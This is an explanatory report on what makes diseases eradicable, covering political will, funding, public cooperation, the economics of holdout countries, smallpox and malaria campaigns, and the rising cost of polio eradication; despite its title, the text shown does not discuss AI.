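# Political will, funding and public cooperation as conditions for eradication, from polio to escaped AI

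## What makes a disease eradicable, beyond its biology

Disease eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide by deliberate effort, after which vaccination, spraying and other control measures can stop. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, as certified in 1980 by the World Health Organization (WHO, the health agency of the United Nations). A 2023 review, *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases*, counted 27 infectious conditions, including smallpox, for which health bodies had set such goals. Twentieth-century campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws, a bacterial infection of skin and bone, failed. Campaigns against polio and Guinea worm, a parasite people swallow in drinking water, are still running.

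Biology explains some of why one disease is easier to eradicate than another, and much of the rest depends on people. Governments and donors have to fund the work for decades, and parents have to keep letting vaccinators immunize their children, even after nobody on their street has seen the disease in years.

Walter Dowdle's 1998 paper *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* summarised the conclusions of the Dahlem Workshop, a meeting of specialists the year before, and its terms are still widely used. Control means reducing a disease to a level that a locality finds acceptable and keeping it there through continued effort, as countries do with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means reaching zero in one defined area, as many countries have done with measles or polio, but measures must continue there because the infection can return from outside. Eradication means reaching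 zero everywhere and permanently, so that the work can end. Dowdle adds a further step, extinction, in which the agent no longer exists even in laboratories, and lists no examples of it. The prospect of ending the work is a large part of eradication's political appeal, because a control programme needs government money every year indefinitely, while an eradication programme needs a great deal now but is meant to need none once it succeeds.

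The workshop named three biological indicators that a disease is eradicable: an effective means of interrupting transmission, a practical test accurate enough to find infections that could spread, and an organism that depends on humans, with no other vertebrate host and no ability to multiply in the environment. By 1993, the International Task Force for Disease Eradication, a panel the Carter Center set up in 1988, had evaluated more than 80 candidate diseases and judged only six eradicable.

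### The social and political criteria

The first social and political condition on Dowdle's list is commitment from society as well as from politicians. It must last from the beginning of the campaign to the end, because a failed campaign costs money and damages both the credibility of the health services and the confidence of their workers. Dowdle therefore wants any proposal to face intense scrutiny before the campaign starts.

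People must also agree that the disease matters. Dowdle asks for recognised public health importance, broad international appeal, and a goal that all levels of society regard as worth pursuing. Such agreement can be hard to reach because villagers, ministers and foreign donors may each consider a different disease the most urgent.

An eradication strategy has to work in one country or region before anyone attempts it worldwide. The trial is partly a technical test, but success also builds the political momentum that brings in international support. Technical experts, scientists and decision-makers also have to agree that the disease deserves priority and that eradication is justified.

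Commitment must come from the highest political level, after informed discussion at regional and local levels. Dowdle calls a resolution of the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote on policy each year, a "vital booster". International funders must clearly commit money from the start.

The last condition is fairness, which Dowdle describes as a recurring theme of the workshop. A campaign should address equity and leave behind benefits beyond the end of one disease, such as better clinics or trained staff. He lists the risks that make this necessary: eradication can draw workers and funds away from illnesses that kill more people locally, it may not match a country's own priorities, and people may come to see it as "donor driven". Poor countries with weak health services need particular attention, and they often have the last cases.

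Dowdle sets no threshold for any of these conditions, such as how much commitment is enough or how many experts make a consensus. A disease can meet the biological conditions and still fall short on these. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, reported much concern that measles and rubella did not fully meet the workshop's condition of political commitment. They also reported a view that the list should have included a country's ability to run a strong routine vaccination service.

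### Will, money and cooperation

The Dahlem criteria combine conditions that different people supply. Political will is the readiness of those in power to commit money, authority and attention to a goal, and to keep doing so even when this hurts their own interests. Funding is the money itself, which in poor countries often comes from abroad. Public cooperation is what people outside government must do or allow, such as letting a sprayer into the bedroom, bringing a child for vaccine drops or reporting a case of paralysis. Writers on eradication often treat the three as one. *Evaluation of the International Task Force for Disease Eradication* lists the Task Force's own criteria with political will and popular support under a single heading, which also includes the expected cost of eradication.

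Declared political will does not guarantee lasting funding or public cooperation, as the campaign against malaria showed. In 1955 the World Health Assembly approved a global eradication programme by an overwhelming majority. The method was to spray the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT, which kills mosquitoes that rest there. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) records that the United States supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria account and stopped paying in 1963, which sharply reduced the technical help WHO could give. Campaign managers also generally disregarded the social and cultural barriers that often kept people in remote areas from accepting the work, and health education units rarely had the means to address them. In 1969 the Assembly conceded that some countries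 could not eradicate malaria in the short term. Mosquito resistance to DDT and the lack, from the start, of a workable plan for tropical Africa also contributed.

The effects of funding and political will are easier to separate in single countries. The United States provided DDT to India from the end of the 1950s, and annual malaria cases, which had stood at an estimated 100 million early in the century, fell to about 100,000 in 1965. When the American commitment ended, India was trying to continue its programme but could neither buy nor make enough insecticide, and it fell more than 30% short in 1965–66. By 1976 it had 6 million cases. Mauritius seems to have had the means to continue, but after it was certified malaria-free, its health service stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, and the disease returned following a natural disaster.

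*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) searched the literature for every documented return of malaria after a period of successful suppression, and found 75 in 61 countries. In 68 of them, at least one writer blamed a weakened control programme. About half of the 75 involved a shortage of funds, 32 involved complacency or poor execution, and seven involved communities that would not cooperate, with many events counted in more than one category. These figures count what writers asserted, and only 45 of the 273 suggested causes rested on detailed analysis. The low count for non-cooperation may not apply to vaccination, because letting someone spray the walls once or twice a year arguably takes less trust than letting them give healthy children repeated doses of a vaccine.

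### How these conditions differ from biological ones

The biological conditions for eradication can change, as the political ones can. Dowdle points out that a new tool can suddenly make a disease eradicable. A disease can also become harder to eradicate, as when DDT resistance appeared in Greece in 1951, four years before the global malaria programme began. Still, some features of the human conditions have no real counterpart in the biological ones.

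Political will, funding and public cooperation can lapse partway through a campaign, and the campaign's success can be the cause. In Thailand, foreign aid for malaria control ended in 1970, after the share of blood samples containing the parasite had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years the share was 8.0%. Swaziland's programme shrank from 36 staff to seven once malaria no longer looked like a public health problem, and epidemics followed. Unlike a virus's lack of an animal host, public concern about a disease tends to fall along with cases, so a campaign can meet the criterion of recognised importance when it starts and fail it ten years later because it has done well.

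Political will, funding and public cooperation also depend on how a campaign is run. The malaria programme made international funds available only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods, and many governments set up separate organisations to apply them. Nájera and colleagues describe these organisations as favouring delivering a service over creating demand for it or involving local people. Dowdle similarly warns about excessive pressure on health workers. Unlike a parasite's life cycle, the reception a spraying team gets may depend on how the previous team treated people.

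Political will, funding and public cooperation are hard to measure beforehand. Researchers can test a vaccine in a laboratory and a strategy in a field trial, but they cannot test whether a government will still be funding eradication in year fifteen, under a different president and with a dozen cases left in the country. Leaders also have reasons to claim a commitment they do not have, since foreign money may depend on it.

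### Whether "political will" explains anything

Because political will is hard to measure, critics suspect that the term is empty. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) quotes the political scientist Linn Hammergren, who called it "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon" and complained that it is "never defined except by its absence". *Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley, 2024), a note for the British government, observes that aid agencies find "lack of political will" a convenient explanation when a programme underperforms. *Conceptual and methodological challenges to measuring political commitment to respond to HIV* (Fox, Goldberg and colleagues, 2011) describes researchers who inferred a government's commitment from its country's infection rate, blaming countries where the rate stayed high and praising those where it stayed low. When commitment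 is inferred from results in this way, a lack of political will cannot explain why a campaign failed, because the failure is the only evidence for it.

Political will may still be measurable, even though the objection is right about the procedure. Post and colleagues define political will by the intentions of decision-makers. It exists when enough of those who could pass or block a policy share an understanding of the problem, are committed to supporting a solution, and believe that the solution could work. These intentions are hidden, and a successful outcome is at best evidence of them after the fact. Other signs include funds set aside, penalties for those who do not carry out the policy, and public promises that a leader could not drop without damage to their reputation.

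Fox and colleagues sort the evidence of political commitment into what a government says, what institutions it builds and what it spends, and they prefer money paid out to money pledged. They do not count the delivery of services as a measure of commitment, because commitment is supposed to help explain delivery. A government's words and actions can differ. Fox and colleagues suggest Senegal as a country that spoke openly about HIV but budgeted modestly for it, and Rwanda as one that built institutions and paid for treatment while saying little.

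Political will, when measured separately from the outcome, sometimes fails to predict it. HIV declined in Zimbabwe, Kenya and Haiti without strong government commitment to prevention. Malaria eradication began with an overwhelming vote and failed. Smallpox eradication succeeded, though its budget passed the World Health Assembly in 1966 with only 60 votes when it needed 58, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign. Smallpox was a much easier target biologically, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much will matters. It does suggest that an opening vote is a poor measure of will, since a vote commits a delegate to very little, especially when another country is paying most of the bill.

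Researchers disagree over whether political will should include the ability to act. Post and colleagues include it, arguing that support from people who cannot deliver changes nothing. Fox and colleagues treat the capacity of the state separately. In the highlands of western Kenya, the local government took over the cost of malaria spraying in 1957 and found that it equalled the district's entire health budget. Spraying stopped, and malaria came back. Calling that a lack of will seems wrong, and it points to the wrong remedy, since persuasion would not have paid for the insecticide. Including ability in the definition also means judging will partly by its results. It is more useful to define political will narrowly, as a readiness to make sacrifices.

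*Aligning policymaking in decentralized health systems* recounts that Nigeria's presidents spoke out for polio eradication, a presidential task force supervised the national campaigns, and states that performed badly faced sanctions. These facts might serve as independent evidence of political will, because an observer could have recorded them without knowing whether polio would disappear. But the account looks back from a success to the will that preceded it. Brinkerhoff (2010), in *Unpacking the concept of political will to confront corruption*, finds that people in his field also usually assess will in retrospect. A fair test would record such signs early, in countries that went on to fail as well as in those that succeeded. It would give most weight to the signs that demand the most of a government, such as domestic money spent in a year with few cases, an official dismissed for poor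 vaccination coverage, or a programme that outlives a change of government.

### Polio

Polio is a viral infection that paralyses fewer than one in a hundred of the people who catch it, mostly young children. In 1988, when the world had more than 350,000 paralytic cases a year, the World Health Assembly resolved to end the disease in *Global eradication of poliomyelitis by the year 2000*. The resolution launched the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), which *Geospatial Settlement Data and Immunization Reach in Polio SIAs* describes as a partnership of national governments, WHO, the service club Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the UN children's fund, UNICEF. Its main tool is the oral polio vaccine, cheap drops that contain live, weakened virus. Of the three types of wild (naturally occurring) poliovirus, types 2 and 3 have been eradicated,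 and type 1 remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Public cooperation matters partly because, where too few children are vaccinated, the weakened virus can spread among them for long enough to regain its ability to paralyse, and this vaccine-derived poliovirus then causes outbreaks. Wild virus was still endemic in 20 countries when the 2000 deadline passed, and the target is now 2029, according to *Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication*. In *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*, Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette (2025) list the loss of urgency and political will since the COVID-19 pandemic among the main obstacles, along with falling routine vaccination and poorly run outbreak campaigns. They call the drop in funding in 2025 the most acute problem.

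## Why one country can stop an eradication, and when eradication beats control

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A world without smallpox is a public good because every country can stop vaccinating without making any other less safe. Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, describe eradication as a weakest-link public good, one whose supply depends on the participant who contributes least. A government that controls a disease protects mostly its own people and benefits from whatever effort it makes. Eradication, by contrast, must succeed everywhere, so any country where the disease still circulates can prevent it, whether its government refuses to take part or cannot run a campaign. In 2004 a single Nigerian state, Kano, put the whole polio effort at risk in this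 way.

In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Barrett states the condition formally. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and let p be the share of a country's people who are immune. Each case then produces (1 − p) × R₀ new ones. The disease dies out in that country if this number stays below one, which happens when p is above 1 − 1/R₀. Polio's R₀ is about 6, so its threshold is about 83%. Measles has an R₀ more than twice as large, so its threshold is above 92%. Eradication requires every country to pass the threshold, so a high average is not enough. If nine countries immunise 95% of their people and a tenth, equally large, immunises 70%, the average is 92.5%, well above polio's threshold, but polio survives in the tenth. Barrett assumes a vaccine that never fails and a population that mixes evenly. Real vaccines sometimes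 fail, and unvaccinated families often live near one another, so real campaigns need higher coverage than these percentages.

### Four sets of incentives

WHO cannot order a country to eliminate a disease, so eradication depends largely on whether each government finds elimination worthwhile. Miller and colleagues distinguish four situations, which are easiest to understand with numbers.

Suppose ten countries have the same disease. Each gains 7 in avoided illness if it eliminates the disease at home. If all ten succeed, they can stop vaccinating for good, which is worth another 50 in total, or 5 to each country. A country therefore gains 7 if it eliminates the disease alone and 12 if everyone does. Whether it chooses to do so depends on the cost.

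| Cost of elimination | Net result for a country that acts alone | Net result for that country if all ten act | Net result for the world if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in every country | +1 | +6 | +60 |
| 10 in every country | −3 | +2 | +20 |
| 13 in every country | −6 | −1 | −10 |
| 15 in one country, 10 in the other nine | −8 (the costly country) | −3 (the costly country) | +15 |

If eliminating the disease costs each country 6, every government will do it in its own interest, and the disease will be eradicated without a treaty. Eradication isn't worth attempting at a cost of 13 each, because the ten countries would spend 130 to gain 120.

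At 10, a government that acts alone loses 3, but if all ten act, each comes out 2 ahead. The outcome is then stable if either no government eliminates the disease or all ten do, because no government can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. To move from the bad equilibrium to the good one, each government needs only assurance that the others will finish.

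Assurance does not help when one country faces a cost of 15, perhaps because it has few roads or is at war. Even after the other nine have finished, joining them would leave it 3 worse off. Yet if it joined, the nine would gain 5 each, or 45 in all, and the world would spend 105 to gain 120. Miller and colleagues find this situation the most worrying because eradication would probably require enforcement. WHO has little power to enforce. Barrett (2004) points out in *Eradication versus control* that its constitution lets it adopt regulations against the international spread of disease but not punish a state that ignores them. A systematic review, *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, suggests incentives or penalties aimed at the reluctant country. In the example, the obvious incentive is money. The nine should cover the last country's loss of 3, and any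 one of them would profit even if it paid the full amount alone.

The same problem can arise even when all countries are alike. In Barrett's formal model, each country that eliminates the disease sends fewer infections abroad, so the last one becomes safer without doing anything. If elimination again costs every country 10, and the other nine countries' work saves the last one 3 of the 7 it used to lose to illness, it gains 3 by doing nothing. Spending 10 to join them would leave it with a net gain of only 2, so it stays out, although its joining would be worth 45 to the others. Ordinary disease control has this problem too, since a country has less reason to vaccinate the more its neighbours do.

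### What a holdout can ask for

A holdout is a country, region, firm or person whose refusal alone can keep a campaign from finishing. The country facing a cost of 15 needs a payment of only 3 to break even, but it can ask for far more. Once the other nine countries have finished their own work, any payment up to 45 leaves them better off than letting the disease survive.

If the two sides split the gain evenly, the last country would receive 24, which covers its loss of 3 and gives it half of the remaining 42. The nine expected a joint profit of 18, so they would end up 6 worse off than if they had never begun. They would still pay, because without eradication they have spent 90 on benefits worth 63 and are 27 down. If they had negotiated before spending anything, they would have paid at most 18. The last country's bargaining position therefore improves as the campaign advances, and governments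 that foresee this may decline to start.

A large demand also creates conflict among the payers. Each of the nine gains 5 from eradication, so a payment of 24 needs at least five contributors, and each would rather the others paid. Outsiders cannot easily check what elimination costs a country, so a government whose cost is 10 has a reason to claim 15. If two countries hold out, paying one achieves nothing until the other also agrees.

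This arithmetic assumes that someone in the last country can accept a payment and deliver elimination in return. It describes bargaining between governments better than it describes parents' refusal to vaccinate their children. A government that has lost control of a province cannot deliver elimination there however much it is paid, and parents who believe that a vaccine will harm their children are not asking for money.

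### Why people stop wanting the vaccine

Individuals face a choice like the last country's. In 1997 the economists Pierre-Yves Geoffard and Tomas Philipson argued that a private market for vaccines cannot eradicate a disease. Philipson explains why in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (1999). People seek protection when they see a risk of infection. Vaccination makes the disease rarer, until the risk is so small that nobody thinks the vaccine is worth its price. Babies born after that go unvaccinated, and the number of susceptible people grows. Once each case can again infect more than one other person, the disease returns.

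In Barrett's model, voluntary vaccination always stops short of elimination. The risk to an unvaccinated person falls steadily as coverage rises and reaches zero exactly at the elimination threshold. If vaccination has any drawback for the individual, some people will decline it just before coverage reaches that point. Competition between manufacturers does not solve this, because it lowers the price without bringing it to zero. A monopolist has a reason to keep the price high, since eradication would destroy its market. In Philipson's account, the result is the same whether people judge the danger by what they see today or forecast it correctly.

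Polio drops are free to families, but they take time and carry a small risk. Thompson and Kalkowska (2020), in *Potential Future Use, Costs, and Value of Poliovirus Vaccines*, estimate that the oral vaccine paralyses around one in a million children whose first contact with poliovirus is the vaccine. Type 1 wild virus paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects for the first time. So once a child's chance of ever catching the wild virus falls below one in 5,000, the vaccine is more likely than the wild virus to paralyse that child. (This ignores outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus, which also threaten unvaccinated children.) Few parents make this calculation, but rich countries acted on the same comparison. After eliminating wild polio, they switched to inactivated vaccine, an injection of killed virus that costs much more.

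Governments can subsidise vaccines or make them compulsory, but Philipson expects both to be less effective than they seem. When a subsidy leads one group to get vaccinated, the disease becomes rarer and everyone else has less reason to get vaccinated. Compulsory vaccination has the same effect on people the law does not cover. The people who would gain most from eradication have not been born yet and cannot pay for it.

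This theory is strongest where people have to seek out and buy a vaccine, and weaker where a campaign brings free drops to the door and accepting them takes a minute. It does identify a pressure that grows as a campaign succeeds, and *Towards the endgame and beyond* describes a second. Willing families vaccinate early, so in the endgame, the last phase of a campaign, refusers make up a growing share of the people still unprotected. A refusal rate that hardly mattered in the middle of the campaign can then determine whether it succeeds.

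### Smallpox, the favourable case

The campaign against smallpox had better incentives than any other. According to figures Miller and colleagues take from its official history, it cost $298 million, of which countries with smallpox paid $200 million and international sources paid $98 million. Its benefits were $1.42 billion a year, about $1.07 billion in developing countries and $350 million in industrial ones.

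Rich and poor countries gained from smallpox eradication in different ways. The official history puts India's benefit at 722 million dollars a year, mainly from avoided illness and death. The United States no longer had smallpox but still vaccinated people in case a traveller brought the virus in. Eradication saved it about 150 million dollars a year, including 93 million on vaccination, 42 million in work lost to vaccination and its side effects, and 14.5 million on checks of international traffic. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calculates in a case study that the United States recovers its entire contribution to the campaign every 26 days.

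These figures are rough. The official history extrapolated from India to all developing countries and from the United States to all industrial ones, and another study put India's benefit at 150 million dollars a year, about a fifth as much. Estimates of the ratio of benefit to cost also vary, but even the lowest is extremely high for a public investment. Miller and colleagues give 159 to 1 for the whole campaign, or 483 to 1 if only the international money counts as the cost, and Barrett's earlier paper gives 90 to 1.

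In theory, money should not have been a problem. Barrett (2004) puts the total American saving from smallpox eradication at about 5 billion dollars, after discounting future years at 3%. The United States could have paid the whole international bill and earned its money back fifty times over. In terms of the ten-country example, at least one country gained enough to pay for all the holdouts. Yet the 1966 budget, which passed the World Health Assembly by two votes, was only 2.4 million dollars a year, and in the first seven years of the campaign all donors together gave less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that success was not inevitable.

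Barrett offers two explanations for the shortage. First, a country that would gain even after paying the whole bill may still hold back because it hopes others will contribute or thinks that everyone who benefits should share the cost. Second, the gains within each country were divided among so many people that nobody had much reason to lobby for them. An American voter's share of 150 million dollars a year, for example, was too small to notice. The failure of malaria eradication had also made governments wary.

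Some countries that stood to gain from eradicating smallpox lacked the organisation to do it or had more urgent problems. India decided on its own smallpox programme in 1959, a month after the Assembly voted for eradication, but the attempt failed, largely for administrative reasons. India needed organisation and a better strategy more than persuasion. Its health planners also had emergencies to deal with, and the savings from eradication were years away. In Ethiopia, where smallpox circulated in a mild form, famine was a much bigger problem. Both countries benefited from eradication, but the prospect of a national gain did not make smallpox a priority for officials deciding how to spend that year's budget.

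### Whether to settle for control

*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) finds that holding a disease at a low level indefinitely is never the best policy if eradication is possible, even though eradication is demanding. In the paper's model, the best choice is either a low rate of vaccination or eradication. A country that vaccinates almost enough people to eliminate a disease pays nearly the full price every year, forever. If it spent slightly more, and all other countries did the same, it could stop paying once the disease was eradicated. Economists call this saving the eradication dividend.

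River blindness, which is caused by a parasitic worm that blackflies carry, gives an idea of the size of such savings. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* models treatment in Africa from 2013 to 2045. It estimates a total economic cost of 3.7 billion dollars for control and 2.1 billion for eradication, which is lower because communities could eventually stop treatment. These totals include donated medicine and volunteers' unpaid time. The study's ratios between economic and financial costs imply that the cash cost is roughly the same either way, at 600 to 700 million dollars. The saving therefore goes mostly to the drug's donor and the volunteers, and a finance ministry might see no reason to prefer eradication.

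Eradication can also cost more than control in the short run and still fail. In *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*, Antillon, Huang and colleagues (2021) first find the strategy that prevents the most illness for the money, then calculate the extra cost of switching to one with a better chance of reaching zero. They apply this method to sleeping sickness in three settings. Funders can use the results to decide whether pursuing elimination is worth the extra cost.

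Governments often settle for controlling diseases that could be eradicated. *Polio health economics* notes that the World Health Assembly has never resolved to eradicate measles or rubella, although the Americas interrupted the local spread of both. The Assembly had already chosen to eradicate polio, and the dispute has been over whether to switch to control.

### The dispute over polio

By 2006 the polio campaign was six years past its first deadline, and some of the strongest doubts came from veterans of the smallpox campaign. Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner asked in *Science* whether polio eradication was realistic, and recommended aiming for effective control instead. Arita had run WHO's smallpox unit after Henderson, and Fenner had chaired the commission that certified smallpox as eradicated.

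Henderson also had doubts. In their chapter, he, Miller and colleagues accept that stopping wild polio is possible in theory but find it hard to imagine vaccination ever ending. Some people with immune disorders shed live vaccine virus for years without symptoms, and no known treatment stops the shedding. A preliminary WHO model estimated a more than 60% chance of an outbreak within two years of withdrawing the oral vaccine. In poor countries, five years without vaccination would leave the population no better protected than before the vaccine existed. Miller and colleagues doubted that every health minister would agree to take that risk. If vaccination has to continue, the campaign could reach zero cases without saving the cost of vaccination.

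Thompson and Tebbens (2007), in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis*, defended the original goal of eradication. They modelled polio in the parts of India where it was still endemic and found that vaccination had to become more intense for eradication to succeed. They warned that wavering commitment would lead to failure, more cases and higher total costs. Success makes the campaign look like poor value, because when few children are falling ill, each case prevented costs a great deal. A funder who looks only at this year's figures will want to cut back. Unvaccinated children then accumulate, an outbreak follows, and the campaign has to pay to repeat work it had already done. Thompson and Tebbens say the world must "finish the job" to get the benefits of eradication.

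The argument about wavering is a persuasive warning against half-measures, but it does not show whether the world can finish eradication. A programme that wavers does worse than one that presses on and succeeds, though it may do no worse than one that presses on for another twenty years and fails.

Delay also reduces the value of success. In 2004 Barrett expected polio to be eradicated around 2005 and reported an estimated saving of 1.5 billion dollars a year once vaccination stopped. Discounted at 3%, that saving is worth 50 billion dollars on the day it starts. Moving that day from 2005 to 2029, the current target for eradication, halves its value in 2005. Barrett also notes that money already spent is irrelevant to whether to continue. This strengthens the case for finishing when little more money is needed. But each missed polio deadline has required more funding, and supporters have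 had to make the same case again.

### What the newer models assume

Later work has focused on what happens after the last case of wild polio. Thompson and Kalkowska describe how the planned end of vaccination moved further away. In 2014 GPEI and WHO's advisory group on immunisation recommended one dose of inactivated vaccine in every country before the oral vaccine against type 2 was withdrawn. In 2017 they recommended at least two doses, for at least ten years after oral vaccine use ends. Neither recommendation came with an economic analysis. Thompson and Kalkowska argue that GPEI had in effect adopted high control as its baseline, whether or not eradication succeeds. Barrett and Hoel's model rules out that policy when eradication is feasible.

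The change affects any estimate of what eradication is worth, because each estimate compares eradication with some alternative. Earlier studies compared it with continued use of the cheap oral vaccine. A more recent cost analysis, by Zimmermann, Hagedorn and Lyons, compared it with permanent use of two doses of inactivated vaccine. Against that more expensive alternative, a plan that ends vaccination saves a great deal of money, while one that keeps buying the same two doses saves hardly any on vaccine. Studies that agree on the biology of polio can therefore differ widely in their estimates of how much eradication would save.

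In 2016 countries carried out a partial trial of stopping oral polio vaccination by withdrawing the type 2 vaccine from routine use within a few weeks of one another. The last known case of type 2 wild polio had occurred in 1999. *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication* (Thompson and Badizadegan, 2024) calls the withdrawal a failure. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus continued, and countries had to keep using live type 2 vaccine to fight them. The plan had assumed that countries would first raise immunity to a high level. The result is direct evidence that stopping is dangerous without that immunity, but it does not prove that a better-prepared withdrawal would fail.

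The same review covers 102 studies published between 2020 and early 2024. In one model from early 2020, the campaign was off track, mainly because its vaccination drives were of low quality. Related work identified a schedule of drives that could have ended wild polio in Pakistan and Afghanistan within the 2019–2023 plan if they had reached enough children, but the actual drives did not. The number of modelling groups supported by GPEI's partners doubled over the period, but their influence on policy declined as decisions became less centralised and the groups' findings diverged. Thompson's group, Kid Risk, is among those with GPEI support, and Thompson co-wrote the 2007 defence of eradication and both later papers. This makes the later papers' criticism of the campaign's planning more striking, but it also means much of this economic literature comes from a small group of researchers.

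The case for eradication depends on three premises: that vaccinators can reach enough children in the last places with the disease, that funders will pay until they do, and that countries can then stop vaccinating or at least spend much less on it. The third matters more than public debate about deadlines suggests. Suppose finishing costs 5 units more than control, and success brings a benefit worth 25. Finishing is a good bet if its chance of success is above one in five. If countries keep buying vaccine afterwards and the benefit shrinks to 6, the chance has to be above five in six.

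The case for control depends on cases staying low after the campaign eases off, and on someone paying for vaccination indefinitely. Thompson and Tebbens's model casts doubt on whether cases would stay low. The money is also uncertain, since malaria returned in many countries after funding fell. Barrett's analysis suggests that donors would also have less reason to pay for control than for eradication. A rich country that has already eliminated a disease can expect a return on money it puts into eradication, because it will one day stop vaccinating its own children. If the world settles for control, the country loses that return, and its funding for poorer countries is only aid.

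## The rising cost of ending polio and the loss of donors

In 2025 GPEI had a budget of about $1.1 billion, and wild poliovirus caused 52 known cases of paralysis worldwide, compared with more than 350,000 in 1988. GPEI mostly pays to protect healthy children and to look for the virus. Unlike treating patients, this work doesn't shrink when fewer children fall ill.

### Why spending does not fall with cases

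Vaccinators have to reach nearly every child in the places at risk, even if few of them would have caught polio that year. By GPEI's count, they vaccinated 440 million children in 2025, and that year's budget comes to $2.50 per vaccinated child. The number of children to vaccinate hardly changes from year to year, because every newborn is susceptible and needs several doses. According to Wassilak and colleagues, Afghanistan and Pakistan held 196 oral vaccine campaigns between 2014 and 2024, 90 of them nationwide, in addition to many small ones in response to outbreaks.

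Countries that have got rid of wild polio still need protection from it. Virus from Pakistan reached Malawi and Mozambique in 2021 and 2022 and paralysed nine people there. WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists three samples from Germany containing wild virus, the latest from October 2025. GPEI therefore pays for some preventive campaigns outside Afghanistan and Pakistan, though only what it considers the minimum.

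Looking for the virus gets more expensive as the virus gets rarer. Since only about one first infection in 200 causes paralysis, 52 cases imply at least 10,000 infections, nearly all of them silent. While a country has thousands of cases a year, it does not matter much if doctors miss a few. Near the end, one undetected chain of infections can undo the work, so health workers test sewage to find the virus before it paralyses anyone, since infected people shed it whether or not they feel ill. Wassilak and colleagues report that Afghanistan went from 11 sewage sampling sites in 2014 to 43 in 2024, and Pakistan from 31 to 147. Over the same period, annual cases in the two countries fell from 334 to 99, but the number of districts where the virus was found rose from 74 to 119. Some of that rise reflects the extra sampling, but anyone who looked at cases alone would have thought the virus was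 in retreat.

The last places with polio are usually the hardest to work in. Nigeria detected no wild virus in 2015, and the campaign expected to certify the African region as free of it by 2017. In August 2016, cases appeared in Borno, a northeastern state where insurgents held large areas and disease surveillance had almost stopped. An estimated 469,000 children under five lived in those areas. To find and vaccinate them, the programme searched satellite images for compounds that looked inhabited, tracked its teams through their phones, recruited local informants, and sometimes went in with the army. A vaccination drive in a peaceful city needs none of these measures. The African region was certified free of wild polio in 2020, but access in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan is at least as difficult as it was in Borno.

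The pursuit of funding can also distort the figures that planners rely on. Wassilak and colleagues write that, to obtain more resources, the Afghan and Pakistani programmes overstate how many children they have to vaccinate. The programmes still often report vaccinating more than 100% of this inflated total.

Spending on polio will continue after the last case. In its guide to the 2022–2029 budget, GPEI plans to keep funding for campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan level until transmission stops, then cut it by about 20% a year until certification. After two cuts, about 64% would remain. Donors would still be paying for large campaigns against a disease that no longer paralysed anyone, because only continued vaccination and testing can show that the virus has gone and is not circulating undetected.

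### Missed deadlines and larger budgets

The original deadline for eradicating polio was 2000. Donors have given more than $21 billion since 1988, according to GPEI's *Donors & Financing*. GPEI's strategy for 2022–2026 was meant to complete eradication for $4.8 billion, but in July 2024 its oversight board decided the initiative needed more time. GPEI (2024) moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for wild virus and the end of 2029 for type 2 vaccine-derived virus, and raised the budget to $6.9 billion for 2022–2029.

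The increase pays for three more years of work, but average annual spending falls slightly, from $960 million under the old five-year plan to about $860 million under the new eight-year one. When GPEI announced the extension, donors had already committed $4.5 billion, nearly enough for the old plan. Adding three years raised the shortfall from $0.3 billion to $2.4 billion. At that point, the delay was a bigger financial problem for the campaign than the loss of any donor.

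The true cost is higher than $6.9 billion. The plan leaves out inactivated vaccine, the work required after certification, the time that volunteers and national health workers give, and projects that donors fund separately. According to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) alone put $354 million into polio outside GPEI's budget in 2021 and 2022.

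The new timetable is already slipping. It required wild virus to stop spreading by the end of 2025, two years before certification, but both endemic countries have had new cases in 2026. If GPEI keeps the two-year interval, certification can't come before the end of 2028. Under the plan, type 2 vaccine-derived virus was also expected to stop spreading by the end of 2026. In the twelve months to 19 May 2026, it paralysed 151 people in 12 countries, according to WHO's update for that week. Global Health NOW's *UK Cuts Imperil Polio Eradication* suggests that GPEI will probably have to prepare to postpone the 2029 goal as well.

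Each time GPEI extends its deadline, its next request for money becomes less credible. Finance ministries that have heard since the 1990s that polio is almost finished have reason to doubt it, even when it is true. Still, GPEI has little choice about making this claim, because the promise of an end distinguishes it from other health programmes seeking the same money.

### Case counts

Wild polio cases have risen and fallen several times in recent years. WHO counted 33 in 2018, 176 in 2019, 140 in 2020, 6 in 2021, 30 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 99 in 2024. *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026), from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office (EMRO), lists 52 cases for 2025, down almost half from 2024, with 21 in Afghanistan and 31 in Pakistan.

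Wild polio cases rose again in 2026. By late October WHO had counted 48, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 42, twice its total for all of 2025, and Pakistan had six. On 8 December, *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026* (Rahmati, 2026) put the two countries' total at 60.

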